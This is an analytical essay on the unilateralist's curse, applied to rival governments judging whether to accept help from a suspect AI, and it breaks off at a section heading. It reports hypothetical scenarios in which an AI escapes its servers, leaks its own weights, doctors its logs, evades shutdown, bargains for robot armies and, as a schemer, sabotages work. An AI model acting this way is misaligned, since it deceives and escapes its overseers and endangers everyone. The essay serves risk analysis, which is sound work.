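# The unilateralist's curse when many factions judge one AI's trustworthiness

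## Many factions, one suspect AI

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. Members judge the action differently, and the one who overrates it most goes ahead whatever the others think, so the group acts too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their examples include a scientist who reveals a dangerous virus that most of his colleagues wanted to keep secret, and a country that cools the planet with sulfate aerosols after nineteen others have decided against it.

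The same problem could arise with an artificial intelligence that nobody fully trusts. Suppose it offers help to several rival governments, companies and armed groups. Each could use the help to build weapons, do research or catch up with a stronger neighbor, and each worries about what the others will do with it. Any of them can accept without the others' permission. If the AI turns out to be hostile, a single faction's decision to accept may endanger everyone.

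Here, a *faction* is any body that can decide on its own to accept or refuse the AI's help. A *suspect AI* is one that may be pursuing aims its human partners would reject, and whose real aims they cannot directly check.

### Two imagined offers

The AI risk researcher Carl Shulman described such an offer in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He argued that if great powers distrust one another too much to agree on precautions, those that lag in AI may give a great deal for access to the best systems. An AI that had taken control of its servers could copy itself elsewhere and offer North Korea, China or Russia the technology to catch up with the United States. In return, it could ask for workers and sites to build robots and server farms under its own control. The government would have trouble trusting the AI, but the AI could hand over some things whose value the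 government could verify at once. It could also point out that if this government refused, the leading powers would carry on regardless or another government would take the deal.

Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse. Shulman agreed that one might hope so, but thought the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could promise better treatment afterwards to whoever cooperated, which would require little of it and which he called "not totally unbelievable." It could back the promise with threats, and he expected it to bargain better than the best human politicians. He cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent, in which local allies made up most of the invading force.

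The unilateralist's curse is worrying because one careful government that happens to misjudge the risk is enough to cause harm. Patel's question wrongly supposes that somebody has to be stupid.

Steven Veld describes a longer version in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026). In his scenario, evidence piles up against Agent-4, an American company's best model, and the President orders the company to shut it down. By then Agent-4 has smuggled copies of itself abroad. In November 2027 it leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. It then contacts political leaders in several dozen countries, concedes that they have reason to doubt it, and urges them to doubt the United States more. It offers them technology to match the Americans, full sight of its activities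 and the power to switch it off, and warns that countries that decline will soon fall behind those that accept.

Washington threatens sanctions against any host of Agent-4 and offers a share of its own computing power to countries that admit American inspectors. Its closest allies agree quickly. Over a dozen other countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and begin to use Agent-4, cautiously and for low-stakes tasks. Soon many of them put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles.

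Both cases are imagined. They show what some people who think hard about the subject find plausible, but they are not evidence that an AI will make such an offer or that a government would take it. Veld presents the events as his own view of what is most likely, though 2027 was not his group's median date for superhuman AI. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo found the story "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic," but said similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The group also advocates policy, and in July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

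Veld's story is also more complicated than the curse. Some of his governments underrate the danger, others fear Washington more than the AI, and Agent-4 has been spreading the claim that its shutdown was political. The curse covers only one part of this, simple errors about how dangerous the AI is.

### Why the AI's aims are hard to check

An AI is *misaligned* when the aims it pursues differ from the ones its developers wanted it to have. An aim is an outcome that the system reliably picks actions to bring about, whether or not it has an inner life. Developers train the system by adjusting its weights until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its aims in by hand, and more than one aim can produce behavior that scores well. In a mild case that Veld gives, a hospital network asks a model to update the software that dispenses medicine, and the model removes a safety check because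 its training rewarded speed. Four patients die. Agent-4 is a worse case, which he calls "adversarially misaligned" because it has long-term goals that conflict with its makers' goals and knows that it must work against its makers to achieve its own.

A system of that second kind has good reason to behave well while it is weak. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, contains a vignette about one. (A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its misalignment.) The model would take power if it could, but it knows that it can't. It does what its operators ask most of the time, so its record looks good to them, but it occasionally sabotages work that is hard to evaluate.

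A clean record is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems, and so are the samples that Shulman's AI hands over. Evidence should lower a faction's estimate of the danger only if a treacherous AI would be less likely to produce it than a trustworthy one. A treacherous AI that wants server farms will hand over working technology just as readily, so the faction learns only that the AI is useful, which the faction already knew.

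Promises have the same weakness. Redwood Research notes that an AI has trouble credibly committing to anything people cannot verify, including not attempting a takeover. The organization is hopeful about help that people can check. It is also hopeful about keeping records so that better tools can judge the AI's conduct later, but a later judgment is little use to a government that must answer this month.

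Direct tests may not settle the matter either. In Veld's scenario, the American authorities have Agent-4 and a rival model examine each other. Agent-4 has already doctored its logs, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in its rival, so the human scientists get ambiguous results. The White House concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. Most Chinese experts stay uncertain but lean toward thinking it is the better aligned of the two. Patel offered the parallel of Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades persuading Southern conservatives, shrewd people who had known him for years, that he was their man. He then became, in Patel's judgment, the biggest force for liberalism since Franklin Roosevelt.

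### Estimates and their errors

A faction that cannot check the AI's aims has to estimate the probability that the AI will betray those who accept its help. This is the faction's *risk estimate*. Since the AI either will betray them or won't, the simplest meaning of a 40% "true risk" is that 40 of 100 AIs with the same training, record and test results would betray those who accept their help. A faction's error is the gap between its risk estimate and the true risk.

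Suppose the true risk is 40% and four factions estimate it at 19%, 37%, 43% and 61%. The estimates average 40%, though no faction has the right number. The *standard deviation* measures how widely the estimates scatter. They are 21, 3, 3 and 21 percentage points from the average. The squares of these distances (441, 9, 9 and 441) average 225, and the square root of 225 gives a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

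An error that is the sum of many small, unrelated mistakes tends to follow the *normal distribution*, a bell-shaped curve in which small errors are common and large ones rare. If the average estimate is 40% and the standard deviation is 15 points, about 68% of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the average, between 25% and 55%, and about 95% fall within two, between 10% and 70%. The curve is an approximation here because it extends below 0%, which a probability cannot, but it would put only about four estimates in a thousand there, few enough to ignore.

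An *unbiased* estimate is right on average, though any single one may be too high or too low. The faction at 19% may have used the same methods as the faction at 61% and had worse luck with the tests it happened to run. The curse does not require biased estimates. Bostrom and colleagues give their agents symmetric random errors, with no leaning toward optimism, and the group still acts too often.

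Errors are *independent* when knowing one gives no information about the others. If two factions test the AI separately, each with its own staff and methods, learning that one guessed too low gives no reason to think the other did. If both relied on the same published evaluation and it was wrong, they made a *shared error*.

### The acceptance threshold

How low must a risk estimate be before accepting makes sense? Let *B* be the gain if the AI is trustworthy and *L* the loss if it is not, both measured against a world in which nobody lets it in. Let *p* be the faction's risk estimate. The expected value of accepting is

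(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

A faction that neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake accepts when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *B* > *p* × (*B* + *L*), and so

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the *acceptance threshold*. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 20%. A faction that estimates the risk at 19% expects to gain 0.05*B* by accepting, and one that estimates it at 21% expects to lose 0.05*B*. At 40%, the expected loss is *B*, the amount a trustworthy AI would have brought in. Of the four factions above, only the one at 19% accepts, and at the true risk its expected result is a loss.

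The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. It is 50% if the loss equals the gain, 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 1% if the loss is ninety-nine times the gain. Anyone who thinks betrayal would end human self-government will consider a 20% threshold reckless. Here, 20% is a round number for a danger that is serious but could still tempt a faction to take the risk.

The rule predates the worry about AI. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet. He wrote *P* for the chance that the other party proves trustworthy, *G* for the gain and *L* for the loss, and argued that a rational person places trust when *P*/(1 − *P*) exceeds *L*/*G*. Substituting 1 − *p* for *P* and *B* for *G* makes the two rules the same. One of his cases is a manager at the London bank Hambros who committed £200,000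 to a Norwegian shipowner's debt on the basis of a phone call. The manager knew exactly how much he could lose. He was less sure of the gain, which lay in future business, and the main unknown was whether the shipowner would pay. Coleman thought that this probability is often the least known of the three quantities. A faction judging a suspect AI would have to guess all three.

The economist Harvey James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, complained that Coleman's rule offers no option between trusting and walking away, and that it takes the probability as given. The first complaint applies to Veld's cautious hosts, who start with low-stakes tasks and believe they can shut the AI down. The formula can account for this if *B* and *L* describe the supervised arrangement. Effective supervision raises the threshold because it cuts the loss by more than it cuts the gain. But if the AI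 can evade supervision, the loss stays the same while the faction believes it has shrunk, which is worse than having no supervision.

A persuader can also influence *B* and *L*. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how network marketing recruiters use stories to recast the downside of signing up friends and family as a benefit, until joining looks rational to someone who would have refused before.

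Shulman's AI argues that someone else will accept if you don't. Under Coleman's rule, this argument is weaker than it sounds. If a faction believes that a rival will accept anyway with probability *q*, and that the outcome affects everyone equally, then refusing is worth *q* times the expected value of accepting. The difference between accepting and refusing is (1 − *q*) times that value, which has the same sign for any *q* below 1. The threshold therefore stays at *B*/(*B* + *L*), and the chance that a rival will accept first does not make a bad bet good. The argument is stronger when the host gets something its rivals do not, as Agent-4 promises when it tells prospective hosts that they will leave the others behind.

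### What the argument takes for granted

The threshold turns a risk estimate into a yes or a no. The basic argument then relies on four assumptions to conclude that rival factions will let in a dangerous AI too often, and Bostrom and colleagues build all four into their model.

1. A single yes suffices. Shulman gives a reason to believe this: the more an AI can strengthen its allies, the fewer of them it needs, and a faction with its help might soon be too dangerous to attack. Veld is less sure. In his scenario Agent-4 has over a dozen host countries and a powerful AI ally in China, and the two AIs still put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. The action need not be irreversible, since Bostrom and colleagues find a milder form of the curse even where the group can undo the damage.

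2. The outcome falls on everyone, and it is equally good or bad whoever says yes. This is easiest to believe of the loss, if betrayal means that the AI takes over. The gain is another matter, since a government that hosts the AI expects to gain on its neighbors.

3. The factions care about the common outcome. In the original model every agent wants what is best for all, and they disagree only about what that is. Rival states and armed groups are an awkward fit. The assumption is still useful, because it shows how much trouble error can cause without any help from selfishness.

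4. The factions' errors are independent. Separate intelligence services with separate sources might come close to this. Governments that have all read the same leaked memo, and all received the same letter from the AI, would not.

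## Why the most optimistic faction decides

Bostrom and colleagues use those four assumptions in a small model to calculate how often a group of well-meaning, unbiased judges will do something harmful. Any of *N* agents can take an action whose true value to everybody, *V*, is unknown and may be positive or negative. Each agent's estimate is *V* plus an independent random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

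Suppose *V* is negative, so that everyone ought to leave the action alone. An agent acts anyway if its error is large enough to lift its estimate above zero. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. The probability that a given agent makes this mistake is then

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

Since the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all *N* agents hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. At least one of them acts with probability

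*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In the paper's main example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 15.9% chance of acting wrongly. The chance that at least one agent acts is 29% with two agents, 40% with three, 49.9% with four and 58% with five. Strictly, then, it takes five agents for the probability to pass 50%, not four as Bostrom and colleagues write.

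Although the errors are symmetric, underestimates hardly matter, because one yes is enough for the action to go ahead. If the true value *V* is +1, the group misses out only if all five agents judge the action harmful, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. A footnote in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the average result for *N* agents who simply follow their own estimates as *V* × (1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*). For five agents, an action worth +1 yields almost the full 1 on average. An action worth −1 loses 0.58 on average, whereas agents who knew its true value would lose nothing.

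Another footnote proves that adding agents makes it more likely that someone takes a harmful action. If each agent has a probability *p* above zero of acting, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks toward zero as *N* grows, so with enough agents someone almost certainly acts. The only exception is when there is a limit on how wrong an agent can be, which the normal distribution does not have. For example, if no agent could be off by more than half a point, nobody would take an action worth −1, however many agents considered it.

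### Eleven factions and one AI

Suppose that 11 factions each estimate the risk that a suspect AI will betray whoever accepts its help. The true risk is 40%. Their estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each faction accepts if its estimate is below 20%. These numbers are made up, and the results below are calculated from them rather than from data on real governments.

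This is the same model in different units. With a 20% threshold, accepting at a risk of *r* is worth *B* × (1 − 5*r*), where *B* is again the gain from a trustworthy AI, so accepting at the true risk is worth −*B*. A faction accepts wrongly only if it underrates the risk by more than 20 points, or 1.33 standard deviations, which has a 9% chance of happening.

| Factions | Chance that at least one accepts | Lowest estimate, on average |
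|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 27% |
| 11 | 65% | 16% |
| 20 | 85% | 12% |
| 50 | 99% | 6% |

If eleven factions are each right 91% of the time, at least one lets the AI in about two times out of three, even though each faction seems careful on its own. If a single acceptance is enough to cause the whole outcome, the expected loss rises from 0.09*B* with one faction to 0.65*B* with eleven, without any faction becoming more reckless.

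On average, one of the eleven factions accepts, but all eleven refuse in 35% of cases, exactly one accepts in 39%, and two or more accept in the remaining 26%. Under the model's assumptions, later acceptances add nothing to the damage because the first has already caused all of it.

Estimates can be unbiased even when the faction that acts on one is badly wrong. Suppose a hundred factions estimate this AI's risk, and their estimates average about 40%. About nine estimates fall below the 20% threshold for accepting the AI, and those nine average 13%. The nine factions' methods were no worse than the others', but only factions that underestimated the risk by at least 20 points met the threshold. "Unbiased" describes all the estimates that a method produces, and the accepting factions' estimates are a very unrepresentative sample of them.

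A faction that estimates the risk at 13% can't tell from the estimate itself that it is too low. It expects to gain 0.35*B* by accepting, but at the true risk its expected loss is *B*.

The 13% does not depend on the number of factions. Adding factions makes it more likely that at least one lands in the tail, but the average accepting faction is just as wrong in a group of fifty as in a group of three. The lowest estimate, however, keeps falling as the group grows, and it determines the outcome.

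### What the result depends on

The model leaves out selfishness. Selfish agents would add a separate problem, because an action can be good for one agent and bad for the rest. They would still be subject to the curse, because an agent can overestimate its own gain as easily as it can overestimate the common good.

The model also leaves out individual bias, which would change the numbers. If all eleven factions leaned 10 points toward trusting the AI, so that their estimates averaged 30%, a lone faction would accept 25% of the time, and eleven would let the AI in 96% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this kind of optimism "unrelated to the curse," since a single agent suffers from it too. A lean toward caution helps. If estimates average 50%, a lone faction accepts 2% of the time and eleven factions let the AI in 22% of the time, but fifty factions let it in 68% of the time. Pessimism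 that cancels the curse in a group of one size is not enough in a larger group.

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed in his jury theorem that if people judge independently and each is right more often than not, the group's collective judgment gets better as the group gets bigger. In the running example, the average of the eleven estimates has a standard deviation of only 4.5 points, so about 95% of the time it lies between 31% and 49%. The chance that a majority of the factions would accept is about 2 in 10,000, but if each faction acts on its own, the chance that at least one accepts is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the "obverse" of the theorem, because larger groups have more accurate averages but also more extreme highest and lowest estimates.

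The result depends on how noisy the estimates are. If the standard deviation were 20 points instead of 15, the chance that at least one of the eleven factions accepts would be 85%. At 10 points it would be 22%, and at 5 points about 3 in 10,000. Better tests of the AI can therefore matter more than fewer factions. Cutting the noise by a third, from 15 points to 10, lowers the chance more than cutting the number of factions from eleven to three.

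The expected loss also depends on how dangerous the AI really is. Suppose the noise stays at 15 points and the threshold at 20%. If the true risk is 30%, at least one of the eleven factions accepts 96% of the time, but the loss from acceptance is only 0.5*B*, so the expected loss is 0.48*B*. If the true risk is 60%, the loss from acceptance is 2*B*, but the chance that any faction accepts is only 4%, so the expected loss is 0.08*B*. The running example, at 0.65*B*, is close to the worst case. The expected loss is greatest for AIs whose risk is well above the threshold but not so high that every faction notices it.

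This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that the noise stays the same as the danger rises. An AI that is more dangerous because it is better at hiding its aims could also be harder to judge. If an AI with a true risk of 60% produced estimates with a standard deviation of 25 points, at least one of eleven factions would let it in 46% of the time, and the expected loss would be 0.92*B*.

### The rabbits of Australia

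The plainest historical case that Bostrom and colleagues offer is the European rabbit in Australia. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported rabbits for hunting, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm." They became the country's most hated pest and stripped large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues note that many other people could have introduced rabbits, so the case seems to fit the curse well, with everyone suffering because one person underrated the danger.

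Genetic research supports half of this. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared DNA from 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia. Of those 62, 57 formed a single genetic group that spanned thousands of kilometers, and the researchers traced it to the part of England where Austin's family had gathered his rabbits. His 24 rabbits arrived on Christmas Day 1859, and within three years there were thousands. Rabbits then spread at about 100 kilometers a year, and after 50 years occupied an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal.

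But other people had imported rabbits before Austin. The first fleet of British settlers brought five domestic rabbits to Sydney in 1788, and according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*, at least 90 more importations followed before 1859. None of them led to an invasion. The earlier animals were mostly tame, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, and did badly in the wild. Austin's shipment included wild rabbits, and Alves and colleagues argue that this wild ancestry explains why his rabbits became invasive.

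Austin's neighbors already kept rabbits, and seventy years of harmless importations would have made his opinion look sensible to almost anyone, so he was not a lone optimist among worried neighbors. The evidence for his attitude is thin, because Bostrom and colleagues take the remark about little harm from a 2007 *National Geographic* article. He also stood to benefit personally, since he wanted something to shoot.

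The case does establish that a single yes can be enough. One landowner's shipment had consequences for a continent, and the people who bore them had no say. The case also shows how a track record can mislead. A government might conclude that accepting help from an AI system is safe because dozens of other governments have done so without coming to harm, but that reasoning would fail if the new system differed from the earlier ones in a way that mattered.

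The rabbits also show that being able to undo the action does not remove the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing a mistake wastes resources, that harm may come before anyone notices the mistake, and that agents who disagree may keep spending resources to do and undo the action. Australians built rabbit-proof fences and released the myxoma virus to kill the rabbits, which still cost the country's farmers an estimated $200 million a year. A faction that planned to expel the AI at the first sign of trouble would have to see that sign in time, and a treacherous AI would have good reason to delay it.

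### Overrating the enemy

So far each faction has had to estimate only one thing, but a faction with rivals has to estimate at least one more thing, how badly it needs help against its human enemies. A more dangerous enemy increases *B*, the gain from a trustworthy AI, and so raises the acceptance threshold. If the right threshold is 20%, a faction that overestimates *B* by 50% will set it at 27%.

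A faction can therefore accept wrongly because it thinks the AI is safer than it is, or because it thinks the enemy is worse than it is, or through some mixture of the two. Let *a* be the number of points by which it underrates the AI's risk, and *b* the number of points by which an exaggerated fear of the enemy raises its threshold. (Either can be negative.) With a true risk of 40% and a correct threshold of 20%, the faction accepts when

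*a* + *b* > 20

The selection works on the sum. It favors factions that underrate the AI, and it equally favors factions that exaggerate the enemy. If *a* and *b* are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, there is a simple rule for how much each contributes. Given a total error of *t*, the expected part that comes from misjudging the AI is

*t* × var(*a*) / (var(*a*) + var(*b*))

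where the variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation. The rest comes from misjudging the enemy. Because the rule uses squares, an estimate that is twice as noisy accounts for four times as much of the mistake.

Suppose the standard deviation of *a* is 15 points, as before, and that of *b* is 7.5. The variances are 225 and 56.25, so the sum has a standard deviation of 16.8 points. The chance that a given faction accepts rises from 9% to 12%, and the chance that at least one of eleven accepts rises from 65% to 74%. The average accepting faction is off by 28.2 points, 22.6 from misjudging the AI and 5.6 from misjudging the enemy. It puts the AI's risk at about 17% and would have accepted a risk of up to about 26%.

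If the faction's estimate of its enemy were the less precise one, with the two standard deviations swapped, the proportions would reverse. The average accepting faction would then put the AI's risk at 34%, which is nearly right, but would accept the AI because it had badly misjudged its enemy. Understanding the dangers of AI would therefore not be enough to keep a faction from accepting it.

It is hard to say whether estimates of a rival's intentions or of an AI's aims are noisier in practice. States have watched their rivals for decades and have almost no experience of judging an AI's aims, but rivals conceal things, and a mistake about their intentions can last for years. The two errors may also be correlated. A frightened government has a motive to trust an AI that offers help, so a faction that overestimates the threat from its enemy may also tend to underestimate the danger from the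 AI. When the errors are correlated in this way, their sum varies more, and wrong acceptances become even more common.

### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best historical test of this second kind of error, because he said openly what he had feared. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that experiments in Poland in early 1939 gave him the idea of an atomic bomb. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and he calculated that this chain reaction could release an enormous amount of energy in less than a microsecond. He thought scientists should not work on weapons and tried to put the idea out of his mind, but he kept worrying that German physicists would have fewer scruples.

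Joseph Rotblat spent the summer of 1939 unable to decide whether to work on an atomic bomb. Then Germany overran Poland, and he concluded that the work had to go ahead, so that the threat of retaliation would keep Hitler from using a bomb. In November he raised the matter with James Chadwick, whom he worked for in Liverpool. According to the US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, Chadwick gave him two assistants three days later, and their experiments contributed to the British report that in 1941 helped persuade the Americans to build the bomb.

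Rotblat joined the American project at Los Alamos in early 1944 and saw almost at once that his fear had been "ungrounded." Even the United States, with its industry untouched by the war, was finding the bomb enormously difficult to build, and Germany was losing. He had also misjudged his own side. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a memoir, he wrote that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

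Bostrom and colleagues sum up his later view as two errors. He had overrated the German threat and underrated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively, which correspond to *b* and *a* respectively. Both errors, about the enemy and about the weapon meant to protect him from it, pushed him toward the same decision. By his own account the German threat was the decisive reason, and he left as soon as it was gone.

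One difficulty with this reading is that Rotblat's 1939 estimate may not have been too high. Germany did have a uranium program, and Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how it went astray. German physicists measured the properties of carbon wrongly in 1940, rejected it as a reactor material and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. A German bomb may have been a real possibility even though none was built. A single outcome cannot show that such an estimate was wrong, and the same will be true of any faction's judgment of an AI. If the risk is 40% and the harm does not occur, the faction that guessed 13% will seem to have been right, even though its estimate was too low.

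Rotblat also may not have decided anything for anybody else. Bostrom and colleagues write that he "unilaterally triggered" the British project. He told Chadwick that a bomb would need a chain reaction of fast neutrons, but Finney (2007), in *Joseph Rotblat*, thinks it unclear whether Chadwick got the idea from him or already had it. The British government had also heard about the danger months earlier. Weart reports that the physicist George Thomson decided to warn it after a French team published results on chain reactions in April 1939. Rotblat's case is good evidence that an honest person's fear of an enemy can overcome his fear of a weapon, but it does little to show that his choice changed the outcome.

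The French publication more closely matches a group in which one member can act for all. Early in 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade laboratories outside the dictatorships to keep such results to themselves. His colleagues at Columbia University held back their papers, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists offered their support. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused and cabled that it would publish. Its paper, which estimated that each split atom released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), came out on April 22. Columbia then stopped withholding its papers and published too. German scientists wrote to their government about uranium around the same time, and Weart concludes that the French paper set off officially backed research in both Britain and Germany.

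Joliot's team had several reasons for publishing. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They doubted that every laboratory would keep the pact, and they feared losing credit and funding to those that did not. A mistaken American news release also led them to think the main result was already public. Only their opinion about the bomb is an error of the kind in the model, and it was not an outlier. Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi, two of the world's most respected physicists, also doubted the bomb, yet they had gone along with the silence.

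## The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

In the eleven-faction example, the lowest of the eleven estimates decides the outcome, and it is also the one most likely to be too low. The same problem arises whenever someone acts on whichever of several uncertain estimates looks best. Oil companies and economists debated it decades before Bostrom and colleagues wrote about lone scientists and governments, and they collected a good deal of evidence on how people behave in that situation.

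The *winner's curse* occurs in auctions, where many bidders estimate the value of one item. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win and often pays too much. The *optimizer's curse* affects a single decision-maker who estimates the value of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate, which tends to turn out worse than estimated. In the unilateralist's curse, many agents judge one action, and the result affects everyone.

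| | Who estimates what | Who bears the loss | With a suspect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | Many bidders, one item | The winner | An AI works only for the faction that offers it most |
| Optimizer's curse | One chooser, many options | The chooser | One faction picks among three AIs |
| Unilateralist's curse | Many agents, one action | Everyone | Eleven factions consider one AI, and any of them can let it in |

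### One AI for sale, or three to choose from

Suppose that a suspect AI will work only for the faction that offers it the most server farms, and that a betrayal would hurt only the host. The true risk is 15%, below the 20% threshold, so the AI is worth *B* × (1 − 5 × 0.15), or 0.25*B*, to its host. Eleven factions estimate the risk with unbiased errors and a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest estimate will be about 7% on average, which makes the AI look worth 0.65*B* to the faction that made it. Even if every faction offers only half of what it thinks the AI is worth, the winner gives up server farms worth about 0.32*B* for an AI worth 0.25*B*.

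The winner has overpaid for an AI that was worth accepting at a lower price, and the other ten factions have lost nothing. In the running example, by contrast, no faction should accept the AI, and the ten that refuse it suffer as much as the one that accepts it.

Now suppose a single faction can choose among three AIs from different developers. Each has a true risk of 40%, and the faction's estimates have the usual standard deviation of 15 points. The arithmetic is the same as for three factions judging one AI. The faction's estimate for its favorite will average about 27%, which is 13 points too low, and there is a 25% chance that at least one of the three will seem safe enough to accept. A faction that keeps looking at suspect AIs until one seems safe enough will eventually find one.

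### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest illustration, a chooser faces three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the average overestimate is about 13 points, the amount by which the faction misjudges its favorite AI.

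The result does not depend on the options being equally good. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through the paper, covers the reasoning behind the general proof. Call the chosen option *i* and the option that is truly best *j*. Write *V* for an estimate and *μ* for a true value. The chooser picked *i* because it had the highest estimate, so *V*ᵢ ≥ *V*ⱼ. Since *j* is truly best, *μ*ᵢ ≤ *μ*ⱼ. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

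*V*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ ≥ *V*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ

The left side is the chooser's disappointment. The right side is the error in the estimate of the best option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the errors don't affect which option is truly best. The disappointment therefore averages at least zero, and exactly zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option. The argument works for errors of any shape, including correlated ones.

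Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the chooser becomes less likely to be misled. Smith and Winkler's original paper overstated how fast it shrinks. After a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out a mistake in their simulation, they published new figures in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007). The expected disappointment for equal options is still 0.85. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 rather than the original 0.22, and at two standard deviations it is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

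A faction choosing among three AIs with true risks of 25%, 40% and 55% picks the safest one 73% of the time, but on average it still thinks its choice is about 8 percentage points safer than it is. Using the uncorrected figure would give 3 points. The new table is relevant to anyone who relied on the 2006 paper to argue that the curse hardly matters when options differ.

Picking the best-looking option need not be a bad decision. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring. If a faction had to accept one of the three AIs and had tested them equally well, its best choice would be the one with the lowest estimate. But a faction can also refuse all three, so it compares the lowest estimate, which selection has biased in that AI's favor, with a known, fixed threshold.

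### Why one chooser can fix this

Smith and Winkler recommend that the chooser decide, before looking at the estimates, what true values are plausible for options of this kind. The chooser then moves each estimate toward that expectation, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates, and picks the option with the best adjusted estimate. This method is called shrinkage, and Smith and Winkler describe it as "disciplined skepticism." It can change the choice as well as the forecast, because an AI that the faction has barely tested will lose more of its apparent advantage than one it has tested thoroughly.

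If the faction has shrunk its estimates properly, using everything it has seen, about 27% of the AIs to which it would assign a corrected risk of 27% will betray their hosts. Choosing among AIs by comparing their corrected figures adds no new information, so on average the faction's favorite will be as risky as its corrected figure indicates. If the faction knows that nearly all AIs of this type have a risk of about 40%, a test result of 27% will barely change its estimate, and it will refuse all three.

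Shrinking an estimate toward a prior expectation works only if that expectation is sound, which is hard to achieve for a new kind of AI. It also requires one chooser to see every estimate that affects the outcome, and eleven rival factions judging one AI do not meet that condition. Each faction can shrink its own estimate, but it does not see the other ten, so its corrected estimate leaves out the fact that ten rivals have refused.

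### Oil leases

Three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first described the winner's curse in 1971. Oil companies had been submitting sealed bids for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) quotes the engineers as saying that since 1950 the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union." They explained that a company could estimate its tracts correctly on average and still do badly, because it tended to win the ones it had overrated. In *On Competitive Bidding*, Oren and Williams (1975) examined the claim with a mathematical model and concluded that it held much more generally than the engineers had supposed.

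Among what the engineers called serious competitors, the highest bid was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest. In the 1969 sale of drilling rights on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, so the winners could have bought the same tracts for less than half as much if they had known their rivals' bids.

Wide disagreement does not prove that the winners lost money. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated the returns on 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. The companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value, even though the oil price rose from $3 to $35 a barrel, which no bidder could have foreseen. Of the leases, 62% were dry and only 22% made a profit. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with a lower discount rate and other assumptions, and found that the industry had made money overall.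 Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Texaco would have done best by bidding 15% of what it offered.

Other evidence suggests that some companies did allow for the problem. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding*, a study of leases on the outer continental shelf, found that when a tract's value was very uncertain, individual firms bid less the more rivals they had, as they should. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, describe two further difficulties in interpreting the field data. Bidders lost money on tracts that attracted seven or more bids, but perhaps only because they had not expected so much competition. And an oil company that complains in public about overbidding may be hoping that its rivals will bid less. Kagel and Levin conclude that the curse is extremely hard to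 establish from field data, and so economists studied it in laboratory experiments.

### Jars of coins

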